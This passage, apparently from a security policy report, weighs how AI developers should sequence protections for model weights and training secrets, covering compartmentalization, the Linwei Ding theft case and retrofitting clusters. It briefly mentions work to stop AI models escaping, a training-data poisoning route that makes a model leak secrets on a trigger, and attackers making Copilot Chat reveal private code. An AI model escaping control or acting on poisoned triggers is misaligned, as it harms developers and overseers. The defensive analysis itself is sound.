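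These companies did a lot in a few months, mostly by changing software, settings and permissions. Neither announced a hardened building, a vetted workforce or new chips as part of these efforts, and adding product engineers could not have delivered any of these by the end of the summer. Much of the work was also meant to prevent AI models from escaping or attacking others. Isolation and reduced access also help against thieves, but training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop someone from stealing its weights.

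Later events suggest that the spring effort wasn't enough even for the work that developers can do quickly. Anthropic later postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to raise its security and safety standards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that by the end of November the company was moving more than 100 employees to this work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. We can't infer much about risk from that number without knowing how serious the issues were, but it shows how much ordinary repair work remained after a company-wide campaign.

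Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors, NDTV reported in *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers should slow down enough to manage the risks, but not stop. A pause gives the slow work more time. But a six-week pause is less than a tenth of the 15 months in the shielded-room example, so a developer that hasn't started the room would gain very little from it.

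### Which quick work will last

Some quick wins remain useful after the move to a stricter environment. Designers of an enclave can use an inventory of where the weights and secrets are kept, and which programs use them, to work out what the enclave has to hold. Access records show which employees need the deepest vetting. If 60 of the 120 people who can reach the weights never do so, a developer that removes their access also halves the number of people it has to vet. The map of outbound data helps engineers choose the enclave's limit on data leaving it.

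Existing code signing will meet only part of the enclave's needs. Anthropic's ASL-3 controls require engineers to sign changes to its most sensitive code, which shows who made each change. The enclave will also need a signature showing that the finished program passed its tests. The developer can keep its signing keys and practices, but it still has to build the tests.

Other quick wins protect things the developer will eventually abandon. Lists of approved browser extensions won't matter once researchers have moved to a network with no internet, nor will repairs to an old shared service once the company switches it off. Anthropic retired some of its old configurations and shared services during the spring effort. Retiring them is often better than repairing them because it leaves less to defend.

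Temporary protection can still be worth the effort. Suppose that securing researchers' current laptops takes ten engineer-weeks. That is about two-thirds of an engineer-week for each month of protection if the isolated network opens in 15 months, but five engineer-weeks a month if it opens in two. In the second case, the developer might do better to restrict what those laptops can reach until the network opens. Large projects tend to finish late, so the developer should use a pessimistic opening date in this calculation.

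### Dividing the staff

One objection is that quick wins will take people and attention away from the slow work. There is always another weakness to fix, each fix produces a visible result, and nobody worries when a building specification is two weeks late. Anthropic, for example, postponed its study of isolated research environments to free staff for general hardening.

It helps to borrow people from other teams, as Anthropic did with its product engineers. They can close unused accounts or make services verify one another, and few of them would otherwise be doing slow work such as negotiating with a chip vendor. But they need guidance from security engineers. If each engineer can guide five newcomers, 150 newcomers will occupy 30 engineers, some of whom may be designing the isolated network. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security and related jobs,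 near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent it had planned for. At a company of 2,000 people with the same share, those 30 engineers would be more than a quarter of the security staff.

A developer can protect the slow work by first assigning people to the tasks where any delay pushes back its finishing date. Early on, these tasks usually need few people, perhaps one to write the building's specification, one to deal with vendors and two to set up vetting. Everyone else can work on quick wins, starting with those that remove the most risk for each week of work. If two quick wins are about equal, the developer should choose the one that the slow work will reuse.

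The order is harder to choose when both jobs need the same person. Suppose the engineer writing the room's specification, which takes a month, is also the only one who can fix a certain weakness, which would take two weeks. Any delay to the specification delays the room's opening. Once open, the room will reduce the monthly chance of theft by one percentage point, so opening it two weeks late adds about half a point of risk. Finishing the specification first leaves the weakness open for an extra month. If the weakness carries a 3 per cent monthly chance of theft, waiting adds 3 points, and the engineer should fix it first. If it carries a 0.2 per cent chance, the engineer should finish the specification first.

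Nobody knows these percentages precisely, but the comparison still helps because the answer is clear for most weaknesses. A working password for the weight servers posted on a public website justifies interrupting anyone, but most of 18,000 assorted issues probably don't. A manager who interrupts a task with no float should record the new finishing date on the same day, so that the company can see how much the fix delayed the work.

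Borrowed staff also need a clear stopping point. Anthropic's exit criteria are a better model than a fixed number of weeks, because a team that leaves on schedule may leave the job half done. A useful criterion is one that someone else can check, such as "every account that can read the weights has a named owner and has been used in the past 90 days". One permanent employee should then repeat the check each month, because unused accounts and forgotten copies will start to build up again once the borrowed engineers leave.

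## Decide whether algorithmic secrets come before weights

A limit on outgoing data can delay the theft of model weights by months, but a training recipe is small enough to get through in seconds. Protecting algorithmic secrets therefore takes separate work, and much of it falls to the same security staff who would otherwise be protecting the weights. People who have studied the problem disagree about which asset those staff should protect first.

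### The case for secrets first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for starting with secrets. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that secrets need protection against the strongest states "years before" weights do. The weights of a dangerous model don't exist until a developer trains it, but researchers may work out how to build it years earlier. If a rival learns those methods, the developer can't take them back, and the rival can use them in every model it trains afterwards.

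Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe would do little for China. He worried more about the methods American developers were then inventing, such as new uses of reinforcement learning, and predicted that crucial ones would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and the public still can't tell whether he was right, since neither a thief nor a victim has much reason to announce a theft. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research every night. Even if Andreessen was right, a developer would still benefit from protecting the methods it hasn't invented yet.

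Aschenbrenner thinks developers can protect their secrets because only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough. He points to trading firms, which manage to keep their advantage even though an employee could give all of it away in an hour's conversation.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, agreed that secrets are much harder to defend than weights. He estimated that about 1,000 employees at a leading US company had broad access to its secrets and could probably reproduce some from memory, and that someone might be able to steal something important by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000. But he did not argue that developers should protect secrets first. In his scenario, China steals a model's weights in early 2027, and the leading US company reaches the highest level of protection for weights late that year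 and for secrets only in 2028. He was predicting what companies would do, which may differ from what they should do.

Aschenbrenner didn't recommend putting off work on securing weights either. He wanted developers to start it at once because he thought it would probably take many years and it had to be ready when a dangerous model arrived. The dispute is therefore mostly about which protections must be *working* first. A developer could accept his whole argument and restrict access to its secrets this month while also starting the specification for a hardened room.

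### What each theft is worth

The value of a stolen method depends on how quickly methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result halves about every eight months. That is one and a half halvings a year, so this year's methods get about 2.8 times as much out of the same chips as last year's.

Other estimates are close to this. The RAND researchers cite a gain of about threefold a year from *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. Aschenbrenner assumed about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude), plus further gains from better ways of using a finished model. But the uncertainty around each estimate is large. Anson Ho and colleagues' eight-month figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about five to 14 months, so a year of progress in methods could match anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3 times the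 computing power. The estimates are also averages for the whole field, and one company's unpublished secrets account for only part of a year's progress.

Aschenbrenner claimed that American secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times the computing power. At 2.8-fold a year, a tenfold advantage takes a little over two years and a hundredfold one about four and a half. His claim therefore holds only if the thief would otherwise be years behind, as Aschenbrenner expected.

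A stolen model is different because the thief can use it immediately, but it soon falls behind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. With better methods included, *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for how well the methods use it) has grown about 14-fold a year.

Suppose a thief has a tenth of the victim's chips and uses methods that are a year behind the victim's. Both sides keep buying chips at the same rate. The table shows the effective compute used to train the thief's best model as a percentage of that used to train the victim's newest model. It leaves out the months a thief would need to train a model with stolen methods.

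| What the thief steals, once | At the theft | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| A year of methods, and it keeps the gain | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A year of methods that it would have learned anyway within a year | 10% | 5.9% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| The weights of the newest model | 100% | 27% | 7% | 0.5% |

In the second row, the thief builds on what it stole and keeps improving as fast as the victim. After about ten months, the stolen methods are worth more to it than the stolen weights. In the third row, the thief learns everything a year late from papers and former employees, so the theft only gives it that knowledge sooner. The stolen weights are then worth more than the methods until the weights become obsolete, at about 15 months.

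So the case for protecting secrets first depends on whether the thief keeps the gain. It's stronger if the thief has a spy who passes on new methods every month, because that keeps the thief at 10 per cent even if each method stays secret for only a short time. It's weaker if the thief has few chips, since a tenth of very little computing power is not much use. The percentages also measure only computing power, and a model at 27 per cent of the frontier might be good enough to break into a bank's computers.

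### Why weights may be more urgent

People who put weights before algorithmic secrets more often assume that order than argue for it. In 2024, RAND called weights the "critical leverage point" and the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work to explain why it was studying them, but it did not compare them with secrets. The best reasons for protecting weights first are based on what different thieves can do.

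A criminal group that steals a model can rent enough chips to run it. The same group could do little with a method for training a leading model except sell it to someone better equipped. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that techniques for improving a model after its main training can be cheap enough for a small team to apply to a model anyone can download, and that some of these techniques could make that model more dangerous.

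The slow decline of a stolen model's value also offers little protection if the model is already dangerous. A thief with a model that can attack well-defended computers by itself could do the damage in the first week. Aschenbrenner himself most feared that China would steal the weights of a model able to automate AI research. The thief might use such a model to build better ones, and so might not fall behind as the table suggests.

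Some secrets will also spread whatever the developer does. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and researchers who change jobs take what they know with them. Companies publish papers, and outsiders can work out methods from products. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own, R1, four months later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of reasoning models as an example of something outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

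DeepSeek is evidence for both sides. Its models matched leading American ones on several benchmarks, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing power and budget, which suggests that good methods can make up for a shortage of chips. But DeepSeek appears to have achieved this partly through its own inventions, so keeping American secrets safe would not have stopped it. The gap is also smaller than it sounds, because the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported covered only the final training run of one model, and analysts have put its hardware spending at well over $500 million.

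Protecting secrets probably also slows research more than protecting weights does, because researchers use the secrets all day. Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a lead should accept research at 90 per cent of its normal speed if the alternative is having everything stolen. He admitted that a company might suffer if it alone slowed down.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how far the developer's methods are ahead of the thief's. Research at 90 per cent speed loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If the lead is 12 months, a complete leak would erase all 12, so the protection is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of such a leak by more than 10 percentage points. If the lead is only three months, the protection has to cut that chance by more than 40 points. Few security measures could do that, so a developer with such a short lead should choose measures that barely slow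 research.

Finally, a thief can work out some algorithmic secrets from stolen weights, and each ISL includes the matching SL for weights. On RAND's scale, putting secrets first can therefore only mean adding the special measures for secrets early while the work to secure weights continues.

### How RAND studied the theft of secrets

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the most detailed public study of how secrets leak. Its expert opinions were 14 months old at publication, because they came from a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Before the workshop, participants rated how feasible each attack would be and how well security measures would work. The researchers then compared the attackers' perceived abilities with the perceived strength of the defences, and adjusted the security levels where the defences looked too weak or excessive.

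The final list has 44 routes of attack, 38 of which came from RAND's earlier work on weights. Five of the six additions involve people and places. A spy can draw information out of a researcher in a friendly conversation, hire a former employee, read a screen over someone's shoulder, film a whiteboard from across the street or hide a microphone in a meeting room. In the sixth, an attacker plants material in a model's training data so that the finished model reveals secrets when it is given a particular trigger.

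Participants consistently rated human intelligence, meaning spying through people, as the most serious threat. A researcher may not realise she's giving anything away. At a conference, for example, someone might ask why her team abandoned an approach, and an honest answer could save a rival months of failed experiments.

The study is a limited guide to priorities because it drew on only 20 workshop participants and eight interviews. Four participants had expertise in security engineering and four in security leadership, but only one in AI research. AI researchers, who would bear most of the inconvenience, therefore had little say. Participants also gave yes-or-no ratings, which the study combined into a five-point scale. A high score may therefore mean that many experts thought an attack was possible, even if none of them thought it was easy.

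The researchers did not estimate how much any particular theft would cost, and they took no position on which secrets a developer should protect. A developer can use their work to learn what it would need to defend against a given attacker, but not to decide whether to build those defenses before protecting its weights.

### Dividing secrets into compartments

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalization as the main way to protect secrets, and their experts strongly agreed. The method becomes stricter with each level:

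| Level | How the developer divides its secrets |
|---|---|
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it |
| ISL3 | Each compartment has a written definition, a list of members and its own confidentiality agreement, and the login system enforces the list |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys and the operating system itself keep compartments apart, even from administrators, and outside testers examine each one |
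| ISL5 | Nobody belongs to more than one of the top compartments, and each buys its equipment through separate suppliers |

The arithmetic shows why experts like it. Dean guessed that up to 1 per cent of employees with access to a leading company's secrets might be working for a foreign state, starting from a rate of 0.5 per cent that he considered roughly consistent with the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. Suppose a developer has ten important secrets and 400 researchers who know all of them. If each researcher has an independent 1 per cent chance of being a spy, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one is a spy and could pass on all ten secrets. The developer would then lose 9.8 secrets on average.

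Now suppose each secret has its own compartment of 40 people. Each compartment has a 33 per cent chance of containing a spy, so the expected loss falls to 3.3 secrets. That is a big improvement without better vetting, but the developer still loses a third of its secrets on average.

But research often combines ideas. A researcher testing whether a new architecture works with a new way of cleaning data needs to understand both. If every researcher joins two compartments, each compartment has 80 members and the expected loss rises to 5.5 secrets. This is why ISL5 forbids overlapping membership at the top, and why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI developers will find that rule particularly hard to follow.

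A developer can keep some of the benefit of sharing between teams by having them share results but not methods. One team could give another access to a finished data-cleaning tool on an internal server, with instructions for using it, and keep the code to itself. The second team can then run its experiment without learning how the tool works. This won't help if the two methods interact in ways that cause problems only someone who understands both can fix.

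An AI assistant that can read every compartment can undo these divisions. In 2025, security researchers showed that attackers could make GitHub's Copilot Chat assistant reveal source code and passwords from private projects.

Drawing the boundaries is slow because it may require reorganising research teams. A developer can begin by listing its ten or so most valuable secrets and the people who need the details of each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that anyone who might need ISL3 or higher within several years also prepare secure buildings, staff screening and checks on suppliers. These preparations overlap heavily with the slow work of securing weights, so a developer that has started that work already has much of what it needs to protect its secrets.

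### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding, the Google engineer Thiergart mentioned as an example of an insider, worked on the infrastructure of Google's AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* (2026), prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving, he downloaded them to his own computer. During this period he was discussing a senior job at one Chinese start-up and founding another.

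The files described Google's AI chips, the software that lets chips communicate, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and a custom network component. In their published descriptions, prosecutors mention no model weights or training methods. In November 2023, Ding circulated a document from his company with a plan to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* (2026). The case is therefore better evidence of how technical knowledge leaves a company than of how much a training method is worth.

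In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the other seven but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (2026) reported. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, nearly twice the top of the standard range.

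Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (2026), and the Israeli news site Kikar reports that the Justice Department is appealing against the decision on espionage. On 19 October, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and on MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that it accused of financing the company. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026).

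Ding's theft was unsophisticated but it worked, which makes it a useful test of controls. Prosecutors said at the trial that he took more than 500 files. Over about 49 weeks, that is roughly ten files a week, far too little data for a limit on outbound volume to catch. A block on uploads to personal accounts would probably have mattered most, because it would have worked from the first day whatever his motives were. But the block has to recognise whose account is receiving the files, because Ding used a Google Cloud account, and a filter that allowed all traffic to Google's own services would have let them through.

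The block would also have to examine the text itself. The original March 2024 indictment alleged that Ding copied material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted it to PDF files and then uploaded them. A sensitivity label on the original file wouldn't have carried over to the copy. RAND's list for ISL3 includes clipboard controls and software that scans outgoing data for sensitive content, and a developer would need the two to work together.

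Compartmentalization might have reduced the loss. Ding's lawyers argued that a wide range of Google employees and contractors had access to many of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury convicted him, but if his lawyers were right about the access, Google could have restricted those documents, except for any files Ding needed for his job.

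Procedures for departing staff would have come too late to stop Ding, who did the copying while Google still employed him. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nonetheless use the case, without naming him, as an example of the risk from former employees. A rule against undisclosed outside jobs wouldn't have been enough either, because he hid his Chinese companies from Google. Prosecutors alleged that he had an intern use his badge to make him appear to be in the office while he was in China. Software that compared badge records with the location of his logins might have detected the mismatch.

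More than four years passed between the thief's first upload and the sentencing, so a developer can't rely on the courts to contain a leak.

### Choosing an order

A developer can settle the order by looking at particular assets, the attackers who could use them, and the dates on which protection would start to matter:

1. For each important secret, estimate when rivals will have it without stealing it. A protection that will take longer than that to set up can't help this secret, though it may help later ones.
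2. For each model, ask what a thief could do with it that a freely available model doesn't already allow. If the answer is something dangerous, the need-by date for protecting its weights has already arrived.
3. List the likely attackers and cross out any theft they couldn't exploit or sell. Training methods are most useful to an attacker with plenty of chips, while almost anyone can use stolen weights.
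4. Start with measures that protect both assets, such as removing unused access. Then protect the asset that would do more harm if someone stole it this month, and start the slow work for the other by its latest safe start date.

The two developers below are invented, and both begin on 1 November 2026.

| | Smaller developer | Larger developer |
|---|---|---|
| Best secret | A training method that rivals will probably need 24 months to find | Several methods that rivals will probably find within four months |
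| Best model | No more capable than free models | Can find and exploit unknown software flaws without guidance |
| Main attacker | A state-backed rival with many chips | The same rival, and criminals who could run a model but not train one |
| Protects first | Secrets | Weights |

The smaller developer would lose very little if someone stole its weights today, because the thief could download something just as good. Theft of its training method would do more harm. The developer can restrict the details to the 30 people who need them within a month, and block uploads to personal accounts within three. If formal compartments take nine months, they'll be ready on 1 August 2027 and can protect the method for 15 months before rivals are likely to find it themselves.

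The developer still has to plan for protecting its weights. Suppose it expects its first dangerous model on 1 March 2029. A shielded room takes 15 months and activation takes another six, so it must start the room by 1 June 2027. It can assign most of its security staff to protecting algorithmic secrets for the first seven months, as long as someone writes the room's specification before the June deadline.

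The larger developer would need nine months to set up compartments, and rivals would probably have found its current methods five months before they were ready. Its model is already dangerous, and OpenAI's experience with Astra shows that such a model can arrive with only weeks of warning. The developer should spend the first weeks removing copies of the weights and access to them, then set outbound limits and require two people to approve each use. It also has to start work on the room immediately, although it will be late, and decide whether the model is safe to keep running until the room is ready.

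This developer shouldn't ignore its algorithmic secrets. It can implement the ISL2 measures with few resources, and it can plan compartments around the research it expects to be doing in August 2027, since the compartments will protect the methods used then.

Either developer may have to change its order. If the smaller one finds in spring 2027 that its newest model is as capable as the larger one's, protecting its weights will become urgent two years early, and it will have no secure room to keep them in. If the larger one discovers a method that rivals are unlikely to find for years, it should restrict the details to a few people that week, before anyone presents them at a company-wide meeting.

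## Choose between new secure clusters and retrofitting

Whichever asset a developer protects first, it can either build a new cluster with security in the design or retrofit the clusters and research environments it already uses. Most developers will need to do some of both, because some controls are easy to add to an existing cluster and others are very hard to add.

### What an existing cluster can take

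The table sorts controls by what the developer has to stop or replace before it can add them.

| How the developer adds the control | Examples | Disruption |
|---|---|---|
| In place | Access rights, outbound traffic limits, login keys, logging | Some programs break and need repair |
| With an outage or partial rebuild | Separate networks, shielded racks, hardware limits on outgoing data | Part or all of the cluster stops for days or weeks |
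| Practically only in something new | A better site, a continuous shielded perimeter, memory protection inside the AI chips | The developer has to replace the building or the chips |

Access rights and traffic limits are mostly settings. An engineer can apply a new rule to one service, watch what breaks and reverse the rule within minutes, so mistakes do little harm. But an intruder who takes over the underlying servers may be able to reverse the rule too.

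If research, office and server-management traffic share the same switches, changing settings isn't enough to separate the network. Technicians have to install a second set of switches, recable the servers and test both networks. They can't easily do this during a training run, which may use thousands of chips. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the failure of a single machine can halt a run of several weeks. Installing shielded racks also requires a shutdown, because technicians have to take the servers out of the old racks.

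Shutting down a cluster to retrofit it can cost more than the new equipment. A $2 billion cluster that stays useful for five years loses about $1.1 million of its value a day, so a 30-day shutdown costs about $33 million on top of the contractor's fees. The developer can avoid most of that loss by doing the same work when it replaces the chips, because the old machines have to come out then anyway.

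Retrofits for AI are also difficult because crews have to work inside running data centres, around old equipment and with outdated documentation, according to ASHRAE, the professional society for heating and cooling engineers. A security crew would have the same problem. If a cable diagram were missing, the crew could overlook a line through which a thief could send out the weights.

Other controls are practical only if the developer builds from scratch. It can't move a remote site closer to its guards or add circuits to a finished chip. Retrofitting a continuous shield would mean fitting it behind every duct and pipe already fixed to the wall.

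A new secure cluster doesn't always need a new data centre. The new chips can go into an existing hall that has enough power and cooling. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls hardened areas Red Zones and ordinary ones Black Zones, and allows both in the same facility as long as no network connects them. So a developer could build one new secure hall on a site it already owns, if the site's location and outer defences are good enough.

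The property news outlet Bisnow reports that owners rarely convert older data centres for AI, which needs far more power, new cooling and stronger structures. That is a good reason not to buy an old building for an enclave, but it applies less to a cluster that a developer recently built for AI, which already has the power and cooling.

### The case for building new

The SL5 Task Force wrote in its draft that the slow capabilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". It was warning developers not to leave the work until an emergency, not ruling out every existing building.

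Harris and Harris (2025) go further in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They conclude that a US government-backed project to build AI far more capable than people would need a new data centre with security built in "from the ground up". Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security, spent a year studying how the United States could run such a project. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured a data centre with former special forces operators.

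One of their reasons is that designers have to plan for leaking signals, for example by keeping air ducts a minimum distance from sensitive equipment. Another is that many transformers, generators and cables come from China, and a manufacturer could plant something in them that an ordinary inspection would miss. A developer that retrofits an existing building keeps the parts already installed there, along with anything planted in them.

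An unnamed security expert who often works with leading AI developers said that reaching SL4 would take at least 1.5 to 2 years and a "massive investment". The expert thought SL5 would almost certainly need entirely new facilities, and several other specialists agreed.

Their argument is worth taking seriously for SL5, but outsiders can't check much of it because most of the sources are anonymous and the published version has long redactions. The brothers were also planning for a system that the government would treat as a weapon, so a developer aiming for SL3 or SL4 could accept the whole argument and still retrofit.

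They are also less opposed to retrofitting than their summary suggests. They write that data centres "probably" can't be retrofitted to meet the SL4 and SL5 criteria, but ask the government to fund experimental retrofits as well as new prototypes. The first could be as small as a single chip or a group of eight, which testers would attack before anyone built a larger version. They also describe a type of physical attack that would cost $20,000 to $30,000 and disable a $2 billion site for at least six months. According to one of the operators, simple and cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of this attack. An owner should install them now, even if it plans to leave the building.

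### The case against waiting

A new site can take years even if the developer has the money. Energy specialists told Harris and Harris that a gas plant producing hundreds of megawatts takes five to seven years to set up. Removing delays in permits and supplies might cut that to just over two years, but gas turbines were already sold out in 2025. A developer can avoid some of the wait by taking over a site that already has power, but then has to accept its location.

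While a new cluster is being built, the weights and secrets stay in today's systems. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about a flaw that he believed would have let any employee copy the company's model weights unnoticed. He said testers had recorded the flaw internally, but it then went unaddressed for months. This is one person's account, and he didn't know whether the company had since fixed it. If he was right, the flaw needed a software fix, and constructing a new building would not have protected the weights in the meantime.

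A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much waiting matters. Suppose the monthly chance of theft is 1 per cent today. Quick limits cut it to 0.8 per cent after three months, a retrofit to 0.6 per cent after nine months, and a new cluster to 0.3 per cent after two years. The table gives the sum of the monthly chances under three plans.

| Plan | Total over 3 years (percentage points) | Total over 5 years (percentage points) |
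|---|---|---|
| New cluster only | 27.6 | 34.8 |
| Retrofit only | 25.2 | 39.6 |
| Quick limits, then a retrofit, then a new cluster | 20.4 | 27.6 |

The retrofit is better than the new cluster for the first 44 months and worse after that. A developer that expects the greatest danger within three years should therefore give the retrofit more weight than a developer planning for the 2030s.

Doing everything gives the lowest risk, but it costs the most and may overload the staff. In this example, the retrofit lowers risk by three points beyond what the quick limits achieve. Each month that it delays the new cluster adds 0.3 points, so a ten-month delay would cancel the benefit. The developer should check whether both projects depend on the same network engineers before approving them.

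### Do late fixes cost many times more?

People who favour building security in from the start often say that a late fix costs many times more than an early one. The usual numbers come from software. A Synopsys blog post on fixing bugs and security issues repeated a sixfold figure that it credited to IBM's Systems Sciences Institute.

In the best-known version, from a textbook by Roger Pressman, a mistake that costs one unit to correct during design costs 6.5 units just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Pressman cited a set of IBM course notes from 1981. Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book about folklore in software engineering, searched for the study behind them. The programmer Hillel Wayne, summarizing the search in his newsletter Computer Things, writes that the study doesn't exist.

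TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) traces the general idea to 1976, when the software engineer Barry Boehm drew a curve of repair costs rising through each phase of a project. Later versions added a flatter curve for small projects. Bossavit found this evidence poor as well. TechWell reports that he thought the few studies Boehm cited had been misrepresented, and that one of them showed a two-to-one ratio in the opposite direction.

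Another popular chart has similar problems. According to *Diseased disciplines*, the chart's author admitted in an earlier article that his study hadn't accurately recorded how long engineers took to fix defects, so he used averages from other studies. A later version of the chart also reversed its meaning. The original claim was that an early mistake costs more the later someone finds it, but the altered chart showed that, among defects found after release, the earliest mistakes cost the most.

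Chuniversiteit's *Are bugs more expensive to fix in production?* describes a study of 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, in which Tim Menzies and colleagues found no consistent sign that delayed issues were harder to resolve. The teams all used the same disciplined way of working, so less careful teams might have done worse.

ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* points out that finding a mistake early also takes effort. People may be unwilling to read a requirements document but happy to try a working program. Similarly, researchers may ignore the written plan for a secure cluster but find its worst problem within an hour of using a prototype.

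This evidence doesn't justify multiplying a data-centre budget by 100. Much of the criticism comes from Bossavit, but people who quote the multipliers should show where the figures come from, and they haven't. Guo and Tomlinson also write that building security in from the start lowers the cost of fixing problems, but they give no figure or source.

None of this shows that late changes to a building are cheap. Changing code doesn't require taking down a wall, so software averages are weak evidence of whether adding shielding late is expensive. The developer should assess each control separately, counting what workers would have to remove, how long the cluster would be off and what a thief could take in the meantime. An access rule costs about the same to add this year or next, apart from the added exposure, but a buried cable route costs much more after the concrete is poured.

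### The embassy in Moscow

The United States learned how expensive a compromised building can be when it built a new embassy in Moscow. Under an agreement between the two countries, Soviet workers began construction in 1979, partly using concrete sections that they cast elsewhere without American inspectors watching. American officials expected to find and remove any listening devices later, but the Soviets had built them into the structure. The United States stopped the work in 1985.

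In 1988, President Reagan recommended demolishing the building. Officials and Congress then argued for years about whether to demolish it, repair it or add to it. In the end, workers removed the top two floors and built four new ones. The builders were Americans with security clearances, using materials shipped from the United States. The embassy opened in 2000, 15 years after the work had stopped, and the reconstruction cost about $240 million.

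In the end, staff did their sensitive work on the new floors and ordinary work on the lower ones, which nobody could fully trust. An AI developer can divide a site in the same way, with its more valuable work in an enclave in a new hall and the rest in the old ones.

Equipment was much quicker to replace than concrete. In 1984, the National Security Agency replaced the electronic equipment in the old Moscow embassy within months and examined what it had removed. It found bugs inside electric typewriters that had been transmitting what staff typed. If the agency had waited for the new building, the bugs could have kept transmitting for another 16 years.

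The comparison has limits, since an American AI developer doesn't hire a hostile state to construct its buildings. The closest parallel is buying parts from suppliers it can't inspect, so a developer should find out who made the components of an existing building before paying to shield them.

### Old networks and new clouds at the Defense Department

The US Defense Department has compared upgrading its computer networks with building new ones. In November 2022, it published a strategy for moving to zero trust, an approach that checks every user, device and request, including those already inside the network. The whole department was to complete 91 activities by 30 September 2027 to reach the target level, with 61 more for an advanced level.

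The department planned three routes for its agencies, which could upgrade their existing systems, move to commercial clouds, or move to private clouds owned by the government. Upgrading was the basic route, and the department allowed about five years for it. Clouds are attractive because the provider can build many of the controls once for all its customers.

The Navy provided the best early evidence for moving. In tests it reported in 2024, its Flank Speed cloud service met 151 of the 152 activities, almost three years before the deadline. But Flank Speed provides office services such as email and shared documents, which are easier to move than the old systems on a ship. We also can't infer anything from this result about systems that weren't moved.

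The strategy doesn't give the cost of each route, so it isn't evidence that moving is cheaper. The department asked Congress for nearly $1 billion for zero trust in its 2025 budget alone. An AI developer can reasonably infer that a new environment may reach a high standard sooner, but would be unwise to assume that it will save money.

### What the published standards settle

An official standard would make the choice easier, but Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data centres lack established ones. Their NIST draft, Special Publication 800-239, compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and divides the computing environment into four zones: chips, data storage, access points for users and outside data, and management systems.

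The draft's recommendations include detailed logging, continuous checks on users and programs, and human approval before a model goes into service. It mentions limits on data entering and leaving as an option for high-security sites. A developer can add most of this to an existing cluster. But the draft covers only the computing environment, so it can't settle whether a particular site is worth keeping.

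Developers that retrofit old clusters should pay more attention to the limits of ordinary firewalls, which may give less protection than they expect. The Foundation for American Innovation reported in February 2026 that widely used security standards are based on the assumption that most of the important traffic passes in or out of a data centre, where a device can inspect it. But the chips in a training cluster exchange enormous amounts of data with one another, and there may be nowhere to put a device that could inspect it fast enough.

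The foundation recommends adapting existing standards, especially NIST's SP 800-53, until a specialised one appears. Several groups are already working on one. The agenda NIST (2026) published for a July 2026 workshop lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 Standard, and the SL5 Task Force's adaptation of ICD 705 for AI data centres, called "AI705".

The NIST draft is voluntary, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that earlier NIST publications became requirements for government contractors. A developer that signs a long construction contract now should include terms for adopting later requirements at an agreed price.

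### Who controls a leased cluster

A developer that leases its chips can't make all of these changes itself. The operator usually controls the doors, guards, power, repairs and server-management network. The developer controls its accounts, programs and some of the encryption keys, while the chip company writes much of the low-level software.

Guo and Tomlinson call the result a three-way "trust dilemma". Customers want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect its weights, and the operator has to protect the site from harmful code that either might run. They warn that chips shared by several customers may keep traces of one customer's data in memory, where the next customer could read them. Hardware in large clusters also fails every day, sometimes every hour, so repair technicians regularly have reason to handle the machines.

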